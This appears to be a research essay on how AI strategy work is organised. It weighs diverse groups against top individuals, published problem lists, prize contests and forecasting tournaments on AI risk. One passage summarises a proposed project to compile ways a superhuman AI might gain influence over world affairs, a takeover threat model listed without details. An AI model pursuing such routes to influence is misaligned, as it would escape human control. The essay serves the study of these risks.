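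The simulation is still weak support for advice about hiring. Hong and Page described an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 highest scorers and 20 picked at random, a choice similar to the one GovAI faces with its fellowships. Romaniega objects that the theorem does not cover this case, because it compares the single best applicant with a group large enough to include everyone needed to beat that person. The simulation does compare a top group with a random one, but Grim and colleagues showed that its result depends heavily on the landscape. On a random landscape, the "best" solvers are merely lucky, because a solver who does well on one problem is no more likely to do well on the next.

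Grim and colleagues then smoothed the landscapes so that neighbouring answers had similar values. Ability began to carry over from one problem to another, and groups of top performers narrowly won on all but the least smooth of these landscapes. Random groups won again when solvers could draw on a much wider range of step sizes, and increasing the group size also helped them. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, is more critical. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson takes Hong and Page to have shown only that picking the best individuals, as a coach would for a relay team, is not the right rule for every kind of teamwork.

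Outside these models, whether many contributors do better than the best individual seems to depend on the task. Earlier research summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* found that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems.

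AI strategy includes both kinds of work. For the conceptual part, the choice between the strongest individuals and a mixed group depends largely on whether people who have clarified one question are likely to clarify the next. Flynn thought so, since he described disentanglement as an aptitude. If he was right, it makes sense to choose the strongest people. If past successes came from a lucky match between a person and a problem, a mixed group is safer. But the group would also need to be able to agree at once on whether a new answer is better than the old one, as Hong and Page assume their solvers can. Two strategists may well disagree about whether a new framing is an improvement.

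### Parallel search and the cost of coordination

Contributors can also help without combining their answers, if each tries something different and the field needs only one success. Suppose a line of research takes 20 years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year, however long it has already run. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability of no success after t years is e^(−t/20). With ten independent lines, the probability that none has succeeded is e^(−t/2), so the first success comes after 2 years on average. Ten lines running for 2 years take the same total work as one line running for 20.

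This makes a large difference if time is short. A single line of research would have a 22% chance of succeeding within five years, while the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 92%.

If every line needs exactly 20 years because each step has to follow the previous one, running ten lines costs ten times as much and still takes 20 years. Most research probably falls between these extremes. If each line needs ten years of groundwork and then an exponentially distributed wait averaging another ten, running ten lines would cut the average time to the first success from 20 years to 11. Finding a good framing may be closer to the exponential case, since someone could think of the right distinction in the first month, but a specialist in Chinese politics needs years of preparation.

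Shared assumptions are as damaging here as in averaging. If all ten lines rest on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being fatally wrong, there is a 50% chance that they all fail for that reason. If each rests on a separate assumption with the same risk, the chance that they all fail this way is about one in a thousand.

Someone must also recognise which attempt succeeded. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared two methods. In one, people worked separately and the best solution was selected afterwards. In the other, people took turns building on the previous person's solution. In simulations and experiments, the better method depended on the individuals' skill and the problem's complexity. In AI strategy, selecting the best solution may be the weak point, since a wrong framing can look as convincing as a right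 one.

Contributors who work together have to spend time coordinating. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 10 pairs among five people, 45 among ten and 1,225 among fifty.

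If everyone in a group of n people works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours with each colleague, the group has n(41 − n) hours left for research. Ten people have 310 hours, twenty have 420, thirty have 330 and forty have only 40. Organisations avoid this by splitting into teams, but that requires work that can be divided. In disentanglement research, a change to one term may alter every other part of the argument, so the researchers have to keep talking to each other. Forecasters can work separately, so a tournament can add its thousandth entrant without slowing down the rest.

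*The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members work separately, suggests that large groups may still be a poor choice for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. A simple calculation shows one way this can happen. If each of 101 independent voters has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because the obvious answer is wrong, the majority is right about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% if each has a 60% chance.

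### Keeping several approaches alive

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between rival approaches, a problem he called the division of cognitive labour. Suppose that one approach has at most a 60% chance of solving a problem and its rival at most 30%, and that the two are independent. The first researcher on each approach contributes half of its maximum chance, the next adds half of what remains, and so on. Each of ten researchers would correctly judge the first approach more promising, but if they all join it, they will solve the problem with a probability of 60%. If four of them work on the weaker approach instead, the probability rises to 71%.

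Kitcher suggested that personal ambition could help. In the example, if everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to get the credit, each of the ten researchers on the stronger approach has a 6% chance of getting it, while the first to switch to the weaker one would have a 15% chance. Researchers who want the credit will keep switching until three work on the weaker approach, which gives the community a 70% chance of success, close to the best possible. In 2003 another philosopher, Michael Strevens, argued that the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps divide researchers well between approaches.

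AI strategy can't rely on this. Its researchers seldom produce a result that everyone accepts as a discovery, so someone who pursues an unpopular idea may never get credit for being right. Many people also enter the field to do as much good as they can, and they may all crowd into the approach that looks best. A funder could respond by paying some people to work on the approach that most of the field ranks second, but the field may not agree on a ranking. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* criticises models in which scientists with the same evidence always agree on the value of each approach, because real scientists sometimes disagree.

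The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a community can abandon a good approach too early. In models he published in 2007 and 2010, researchers choose between two methods, test the one they think is better and share their results with the colleagues they are linked to. Communities in which everyone sees all the results reach agreement faster than communities with fewer links, but they agree on the worse method more often.

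Early bad luck can lead a whole group to abandon the better option. Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one 55% of the time. Ten trials of the new treatment have a 26% chance of producing four successes or fewer. If everyone hears about such a result and gives up on the new treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If four separate groups each run ten trials, the chance that all four get such a bad result is about 0.5%, and a luckier group can later persuade the others.

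In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor narrowed the finding by running the models over a wider range of settings. Less communication helped mainly when learning was hard, that is, when there were few researchers, small studies and little difference between the methods. Other models gave similar results to Zollman's, at least for complex tasks. According to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, several earlier studies found that groups did better on such tasks with fewer links between members. In *Better than best*, the philosopher J. Wu (2024) simulated groups whose members copy each other's solutions. Groups could do better if members copied a random solution that beat their own, instead of the best one they knew of.

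AI strategy looks like one of the hard cases because it has few researchers and little feedback. But in Zollman's models, new results keep arriving and eventually correct an isolated group. Strategists who cut themselves off could stay wrong for decades, so some contact with outside critics is probably worth the risk of converging too soon.

A field can also mix people by ability but group them by knowledge. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) found in simulations that it was best to mix people with different abilities locally. Grouping people with similar knowledge worked better in the long run, because different bodies of knowledge survived in different parts of the network.

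### How much agreement proves

One reader of Flynn's 2017 post wanted less intellectual centralisation in AI strategy and more people developing their own concepts. This reader argued that if an action looks good from many separately developed perspectives, that is good evidence for taking it. Another reader agreed that people's ideas converge too easily, but had found group brainstorming much more productive than thinking alone.

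The argument about separate perspectives is sound if the views are formed separately. Suppose that a proposed policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each of five analysts has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If all five reach their views independently and all favour the policy, the probability that it is good rises to almost 99%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that all five took their view from the same source, which is itself right 70% of the time. Their agreement then raises the probability to only 74%, barely more than the 70% that one analyst's approval would give.

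The reader who made the argument also proposed a way to get separate views. Several independent teams would each include people such as a deep learning expert, a venture capitalist, a game theorist, a historian and a policy specialist, and the organisers would see whether the teams agreed about anything. Most of these people would not have learned about AI from the field's standard texts, so their errors might be less correlated with those of existing strategists. But if every team started from the same question, they would all inherit any mistake in the organisers' framing. The organisers could reduce that risk by letting some teams choose their own questions.

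## Do published problem lists and prizes draw useful work from outsiders?

People who publish problem lists or offer prizes hope to get help from outsiders. But outsiders can only help with questions that make sense on their own, and many strategic questions depend on each other.

### Making a question small enough to give away

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser posted 25 questions about AI strategy on LessWrong, under the title *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He asked readers to suggest more, and to name the three to five they thought the forum could most easily make progress on. Most of the questions are a sentence or two long. One is "How hard is it to create Friendly AI?" (Friendly AI is an old term for AI whose goals are good for people). Anyone working on it would have had to decide what "hard" means, what evidence is relevant and when to stop.

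Two years later Muehlhauser published a second list, of possible research projects, and he also helped to write guides to individual projects. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser suggest compiling concrete ways in which an AI that can outperform people in any economic role might gain influence over world affairs. They think somebody familiar with a broad range of methods in computer science and robotics should do the work. It would help, they argue, because governments and companies could block specific routes to influence more easily than abstract ones, and because people may take a risk more seriously if they can picture it.

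The method has five steps. The researcher first collects ideas from a forum thread, fiction and people who have thought about the subject, then investigates how plausible the ideas are and works out some details. Third, the researcher checks that none of them would be dangerous to publish. The researcher then writes everything up in an academic style, using one of Bostrom's papers as a model, and finally discusses any general lessons. Grace and Muehlhauser also name five journals that had published similar work, explain why the editors might be interested, and recommend talking to Bostrom.

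All this could save a newcomer weeks of searching, but it helps least with the hardest step, judging which ideas are plausible. That second step gets a single line, and doing it well would take much of the judgement that the field was already short of.

A second guide, House and Muehlhauser's *Project guide*, proposes studying whether people with very high IQs are also better at philosophy, since this affects whether raising human intelligence would make AI safer. House and Muehlhauser point out that the part about reasoning skills would suit psychology journals, and that a paper there need not mention AI. This is a clever way to recruit outsiders, because they can advance their own careers while answering a strategist's question. But this guide has a different problem from the first. To measure philosophical success, the researcher must assume that certain philosophical positions are correct.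 House and Muehlhauser suggest atheism, with a question mark. With such an assumption in place, any competent psychologist could run the study, but a strategist who rejects the assumption would learn little from it.

Other authors tried to show newcomers which questions were ready to work on. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* came out of a January 2015 workshop about futures in which no single AI system or group dominates. The compilers marked an entry "concrete" if it was more likely to come with specific questions and feasible methods. Seven of the nine entries on how such a world might arise have this label, including one on how far ahead the leading team in ordinary software tends to be. Only one of the thirteen entries on what would happen in that world has it, along with two parts of another. A newcomer would therefore not know how to start on a question like the future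 of democracy, though it is closer to what a strategist wants to know than the history of software is.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list written for the funder Open Philanthropy, sorts some of its questions by method, marking, for example, those that suit a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities). Neither Barnard nor Robertson had held a research post in AI governance when they compiled *AI governance and strategy*. Their list includes many questions about other industries and treaties, such as how much voluntary standards have reduced accidents and why the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was so effective. A statistician who knows nothing about AI could work on the question about standards, though Barnard and Robertson warn that good data are hard to find. Somebody else would then have to judge how closely AI resembles aviation or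 banking.

### Putting the pieces back together

Dividing a question is useful only if somebody can combine the answers. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* arranges its questions as a tree. One branch goes from how much to prioritise AI, to how high the existential risk from AI is, to how hard AI safety is, to how hard solvable technical problems are in general. A historian of engineering could study that last question, but if they found that such problems take fifteen years on average, the tree has no rule for turning this into a new estimate of the risk. Convergence Analysis left formal models of how the answers fit together for future work.

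*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) groups its questions by scenario. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In their first scenario, countries jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI development and eventually do so. In the others, the US government races to control AI through a national project, companies carry on developing AI with little regulation, or rival states slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

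The scenarios help a newcomer see how each answer would be used. For example, an estimate of how long a country would need to produce its own AI chips bears on whether threats of sabotage could work. But Barnett and Scher believe that every option except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and many of their questions about the other three are about how to escape from them. A researcher who thinks a national project could go well would want different questions. The agenda contains about 400 questions, and Barnett and Scher admit that many are still "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects".

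Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) proposes eight projects rather than a list of research questions. Five involve setting up a new body, such as an institute for space governance or a coalition of machine learning researchers who would act together if AI developers crossed agreed red lines. The other three are mainly about building tools, including AI systems that can do macrostrategy. A founder could act on this list straight away, and anyone could check whether the organisation now exists, but it would be much harder to tell whether it had made the arrival of advanced AI go better.

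Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, preferred to pose the big questions without dividing them into smaller ones. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), he listed eleven, including how difficult it will be to align AI with human intentions and what a realistic best case would look like. He called most of them extremely hard to investigate productively, and guessed that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time to answer such questions.

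Karnofsky thought narrow reports were reasonable, especially as practice, but that people who tackle the main question directly learn to skip details that don't affect the answer. He also argued that a broad report with many flaws creates better opportunities for narrow work. His example was a report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing computers with biological systems. Other people later wrote reports on and debated many of the topics it handled badly. If that pattern is typical, outsiders may be more useful once someone has attempted a complete answer, because they can see which part they are correcting and how a correction would change the result.

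One reader of Karnofsky's post made a sheet that split one central question into six, each of those into six more, and each of those into six again. This would let 216 participants each take one question, but somebody would still have to combine their answers.

### Who took up the questions?

Nobody seems to have measured how much research these lists produced, so there is only scattered evidence. A grantmaker who hoped to fund people working on Karnofsky's questions asked in the comments to hear from anyone who had started. The grantmaker had met many people who liked the idea of others trying, but few who had put in substantial effort themselves.

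At least two readers responded. One took the question of which well-defined research projects would help with alignment and narrowed it to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. This reader published two posts in May 2022, having warned in advance that they would not fully compare interpretability with other approaches. Another reader posted an answer to the question of how to value different long-run futures. Its forum score was only 4, which suggests that few people noticed it. A list may therefore draw an answer that nobody with influence reads.

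Some of Muehlhauser's questions from 2012 also got published answers, mostly from people already working on the subject. He had asked how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, and in 2013 FHI published a mathematical model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. He had also asked for economic models of brain emulations, software copies of human brains. The economist Robin Hanson published a book about a world full of them in 2016, but he had been writing about the idea since the 1990s.

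The groups that published the lists have also worked on problems from them. AI Impacts proposed collecting records of sudden jumps in AI progress and later studied similar jumps across the history of technology. In November 2025, six months after the MIRI agenda came out, members of the same team published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. They might well all have done this work without a published list.

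Lists have had a clearer influence on later lists. AI Impacts referred readers to Muehlhauser's second list, and Barnard and Robertson drew on several earlier ones. In *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, thanked Muehlhauser for his projects. This link may have mattered more than most, since the survey was partly a guide for people seeking grants, and the institute gave about $7 million to 37 projects in 2015. But most of the survey is technical, and it drew on several other documents, so we can't tell how much of the money Muehlhauser's list affected.

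A list probably has more effect when its author can also hire people. Allan Dafoe wrote the 2018 research agenda *AI Governance* at FHI to help new researchers find their way around the subject. He also founded the group that became GovAI, so he could recruit people to work on the agenda. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the agenda from the effect of the salaries.

A funder with a list of 200 questions could measure the effect of publishing them. It could release a random half, then count how many in each half had received a serious answer three years later. If outsiders had answered 15 of the published questions and 12 of the others, publication might have prompted three answers, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

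### Why open collaboration worked in mathematics

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a mathematical problem together in public. He proposed looking for a simpler proof of one case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which other mathematicians had already proved by advanced methods.

This case concerns strings made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing x in a pattern such as 1x3x with 1, then 2, then 3 gives the strings 1131, 1232 and 1333, which together form a "combinatorial line". The theorem states that any collection containing a fixed share, say 1%, of all the strings of a given length must contain at least one such line if the strings are long enough.

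Gowers asked people to post small ideas as they had them instead of working alone. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and he then announced that they had probably succeeded. The contributors included Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, and a schoolteacher. The group later proved the full theorem, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2012 under the collective name D.H.J. Polymath.

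Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analysed the Polymath Project in 2011 and found that a small percentage of the participants had written most of the content. They also found that nearly everyone had contributed something influential, and that leadership had been important to the project's success. The project therefore supports both sides of the argument about exceptional thinkers, because it relied on a few outstanding mathematicians, but they got useful help from people they would not normally have worked with.

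This was possible because each participant could check the others' steps without knowing or trusting the people who wrote them. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of containing an error. The chance that every step is sound is only 36%. If other readers catch and correct nine errors out of ten, the chance rises to 90%. The steps also fit together by the rules of logic, so once the group had proved every step, it did not have to debate the conclusion.

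Later Polymath projects show the same advantage. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath project reduced the figure to 4,680 and then, using a better method found by James Maynard, to 246. Participants could see from a single number whether an idea had helped. Another project stalled in 2010 on a problem set by Paul Erdős, but others could still rely on the parts that were correct, and Tao used one of its partial results when he solved the problem five years later.

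In an online discussion about whether a national AI project would start an arms race, participants can't verify each other's contributions by reading them closely, as mathematicians could in the open collaboration Polymath. One participant may know a great deal about Chinese politics and another about chip production, but neither can check the other's claims. If the discussion stalls, the next person can't easily tell which of its conclusions to rely on. A published list of problems can copy Polymath's openness, but this alone won't make the contributions checkable.

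### What prizes for strategic work have produced

GoodAI, a Prague company that aims to build general AI, ran an early prize competition for AI strategy. From January to May 2018 it invited solutions to the problems of an AI race, in which developers might neglect safety and a small group might keep the benefits. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* reports 194 registrants from 41 countries and 59 submissions. Marek Rosa (2018), GoodAI's founder and one of the judges, reports in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that he awarded $3,000 to each of three top entries and $2,000 to each of three runners-up, $15,000 in total.

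The judges concluded that no submission was a complete and robust solution. That was a very high standard for a four-month contest, and GoodAI's stated aim at this stage was to collect as diverse a pool of ideas as possible. About half of the winning entries came from people with no obvious connection to the field, including a freelance AI developer, a business consultant, and a screenwriter working with one of his students. All the winners were invited to submit papers to a special issue of a journal. The most visible result came from two winners who already worked on global catastrophic risks, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who published a version of their work there in 2019 with a third author.

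GoodAI had run a technical competition the year before, in which entrants built programs that used learned skills to pick up new ones faster. GoodAI's *Round results* records that the jury chose no winner and split the $7,000 second prize among four finalists. In that competition, entrants could measure their programs against training tasks, and the jury could decide that none was good enough to win.

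In early 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $5,000 for any project idea it liked enough to add to its list. People posted hundreds of ideas. *Optimal strategies for existential security* is a one-paragraph entry calling for a major project in which economists, philosophers and other specialists would work out how to make existential risk permanently negligible. The suggestion is reasonable, but it leaves the strategic question for the sponsor to answer. Short proposals are quick to write and judge, but most of the work remains to be done.

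That September the fund made a far more ambitious offer. It published its own probabilities for how soon AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and promised up to $1.5 million for work that changed those probabilities enough. FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline, and the prize ended with it. Less than two weeks later, Open Philanthropy announced that it would run a contest. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, confirmed that work posted after 23 September 2022 would be eligible, so people could enter work they had already written for the Future Fund.

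Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that would influence Open Philanthropy's views on either the probability that somebody would develop AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control of an AGI, assuming somebody developed one by 2070. The contest drew 135 submissions, and six won prizes of between $25,000 and $50,000, totalling $225,000 (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

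Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the eight people who wrote the winning entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from standard economics that real interest rates would rise if investors expected AI either to make everyone much richer soon or to kill everyone. People who expected to be richer would save less and borrow more, and people who expected to die would have little reason to save. Long-term rates were low, so either investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years or they were badly wrong. Another winner, the health economist Alex Bates, used a method common in his field to show how much the overall estimate of risk depends on uncertainty about each step of an argument.

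Both essays brought in tools that AI strategists had rarely used, which is what a sponsor would hope for from outsiders. Bates posted his in October 2022, while the Future Fund's prize was open, so a prize probably did prompt some of this work. But the essay on interest rates appeared two months before Open Philanthropy's contest opened, so some of the prize money may have rewarded work that people would have done anyway.

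The contest seems to have changed Open Philanthropy's views little. When a reader asked about this, Schukraft replied that he would not interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the staff who had judged them. He added that other employees might have chosen different winners. The judges had looked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's position, so the winning essays are a poor guide to what the entries as a whole concluded.

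The prize money may still have been well spent. If a funder spends $50 million a year on AI, and a contest makes that spending 1% more effective by improving the funder's choices, the gain would be worth $500,000 a year, more than twice the prize money. But nobody outside the funder can tell whether the contest achieved even this, and the funder's staff may not know either.

A smaller 2024 essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy offered $25,000 and attracted 90 entries. The table compares the three contests.

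| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI race (GoodAI, 2018) | $15,000 | 59 | $254 |
| AI worldviews (Open Philanthropy, 2023) | $225,000 | 135 | $1,667 |
| Wisdom and philosophy (2024) | $25,000 | 90 | $278 |

An entrant with average chances who spent 60 hours on an essay could expect about $28 an hour from Open Philanthropy's contest and less than $5 from either of the others. This may be enough for someone who already has a draft or wants to be noticed, but it is a weak incentive for a specialist to spend months learning an unfamiliar subject.

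### Do outsiders find answers that insiders miss?

The best evidence for prizes comes from industrial science. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could submit a solution for a cash award. More than 12,000 scientists took part. An earlier paper by Lakhani, Jeppesen and two colleagues reported that 49 of the problems (about 30%) were solved, after the companies' own laboratories had failed. On average, about 240 people looked at the details of each problem and ten submitted a solution.

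In the 2010 study, Jeppesen and Lakhani found that people were more likely to win if the problem was further from their own field. They also found that women did significantly better than men, and linked this to women's position outside the scientific establishment. Distance from a field may help because a problem that is hard in one discipline sometimes has a known solution in another. In the earlier paper, nearly three quarters of the winners said they had based their solution at least partly on existing work.

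Some of the advantage may arise because companies posted only problems that their own specialists had failed to solve, so the specialists had probably already tried the methods they knew. By contrast, if fewer than 20 people worked full-time on Karnofsky's AI strategy questions in 2022, insiders may have missed many answers simply for lack of time, and a newcomer's unfamiliar methods would be less of an advantage.

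InnoCentive's problems also had two features that most strategic questions lack. A company could describe what it needed, such as a chemical reaction with a certain yield, without explaining its whole business, and it could test proposed solutions in a laboratory. An outsider who knew nothing about the company could therefore win, even if reviewers found the idea implausible before it was tested.

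Without such a test, an unfamiliar background may even count against an entrant. A strategist reading an economist's essay has to judge whether its main assumption is sound, and may mistake an unfamiliar method for an error or be too impressed by it. Readers of the essay on interest rates, for example, could check the data and the algebra, but they still had to decide whether bond prices would reflect the approach of transformative AI. The finding about distant fields therefore probably applies to the parts of strategy that somebody can test, such as a cost estimate or a claim about past treaties, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for the choice of framing.

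### The cost of judging

GoodAI's staff read all 59 submissions and gave the judges an anonymous shortlist. Each judge scored the entries from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptance by the people involved, integrity and novelty. They did this before the panel met to compare results, which stopped them from influencing each other too early. But if the panel simply added up the scores, a proposal with no impact could beat one with the highest impact. The first would get 12 points if it had full marks on the other four criteria, while the second would get 11 if it had 2 points on each.

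Judging entries takes time even when the criteria are good. If three judges each spent an hour on every one of Open Philanthropy's 135 essays, they would need 405 hours in total, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Judges who can recognise a good framing would probably otherwise be doing strategic research themselves, so a contest that attracts weak entries could take more of their time than it saves. Anonymous marking prevents judges from favouring famous names, but it also stops them from saving time by starting with people who have done good work before.

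Mistakes in judging matter more when good entries are rare. Suppose that 3 of the 135 essays are valuable, and that judges shortlist 80% of the valuable ones and 10% of the rest. The shortlist would contain about 2.4 valuable essays and 13.2 others, so only 15% of it would be valuable. If judges shortlisted only 1% of the rest, the share would be about 65%. A larger contest would not improve these percentages unless it attracted a higher proportion of good entries.

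Karnofsky was aware of this problem when he asked what result in AI alignment would deserve a prize of $1 billion. He expected funders to be keen on a well-designed prize of this kind. But he thought defining the goal, guiding entrants and judging their work would take a lot of effort, and he wanted someone to work out what was worth rewarding before the prize began.

A sponsor can make judging easier by offering prizes for answers to questions that events or data will settle, since the judges then only have to apply a scoring rule. Along with its six essay prizes, Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments of this kind.

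## How accurate have forecasting tournaments been about AI?

Some tournament questions about AI have now resolved, so those forecasts can be checked. Forecasters underestimated AI progress on most of the questions that measured it.

### How a tournament works

Many of today's forecasting methods come from a contest that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team recruited thousands of volunteers online to answer IARPA's questions.

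An organiser first writes a question that will have a clear answer by a stated date. "Will AI get much better at mathematics?" is too vague. "Will an AI system reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" is nearly good enough, but the organiser must also specify who decides and whether the system must keep to the human time limit. Each forecaster then gives a probability and can usually revise it until the question closes.

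When the outcome is known, the organiser scores each forecast. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An AI system did reach the gold standard in July 2025. Someone who had given this a probability of 10% would therefore score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who had given it 40% would score 0.36. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (IARPA used the original version of the score, which doubles all these figures.)

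Forecasters do best on this measure by reporting what they really think. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. A single question still reveals little about skill, because events with a probability of 10% do sometimes happen. Organisers therefore average each person's scores over many questions. Some now convert the result to a friendlier scale, the Brier Index, on which 100% means perfect foresight and 50% is the result of always answering 50%. The conversion leaves the rankings unchanged, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out.

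The organiser also combines the forecasts, often by taking the median. The Good Judgment Project then "extremised" its combined forecasts, which means moving them away from 50%. If several people each have different evidence that makes an event 70% likely, their combined evidence should make it more likely than that. One simple method is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. Extremising would be a mistake if everyone had relied on the same evidence.

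Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams. In a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions with short deadlines, so it was unclear how well they would do on AI.

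### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the numbers are probably swapped, since she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions.

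FRI wanted accurate forecasts and also wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants went through four stages, at first alone and later in teams that debated the questions and wrote summaries of their arguments.

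FRI rewarded accuracy on the short-run questions and gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. On questions about dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. The tournament's designers had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments work poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

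The main AI questions were about catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median probability of each disaster by the stated year.

| Disaster caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
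| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for AI-caused extinction was about eight times as high. The two groups also disagreed about other dangers, but the gap in percentage points was largest for AI. For all causes together, the experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

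Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%.

Despite this, the two groups largely agreed about where new money and researchers should go. Both would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and of 100 new researchers.

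Neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

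Participants had more practical explanations. In comments on FRI's announcement, one complained that feedback on forecasts often took more than a week and that team-mates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could handle subjects this complex and wished for calls. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more concerned about AI than most, who thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

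A better format might have helped a little, but lack of time was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview that participants in a smaller follow-up in 2023 spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still converged very little (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

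The exact percentages also need caution. When FRI surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI staff member guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament had not tested that.

### What happened to the 2022 forecasts

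By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred. Three of the four results are scores on tests of AI models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

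| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
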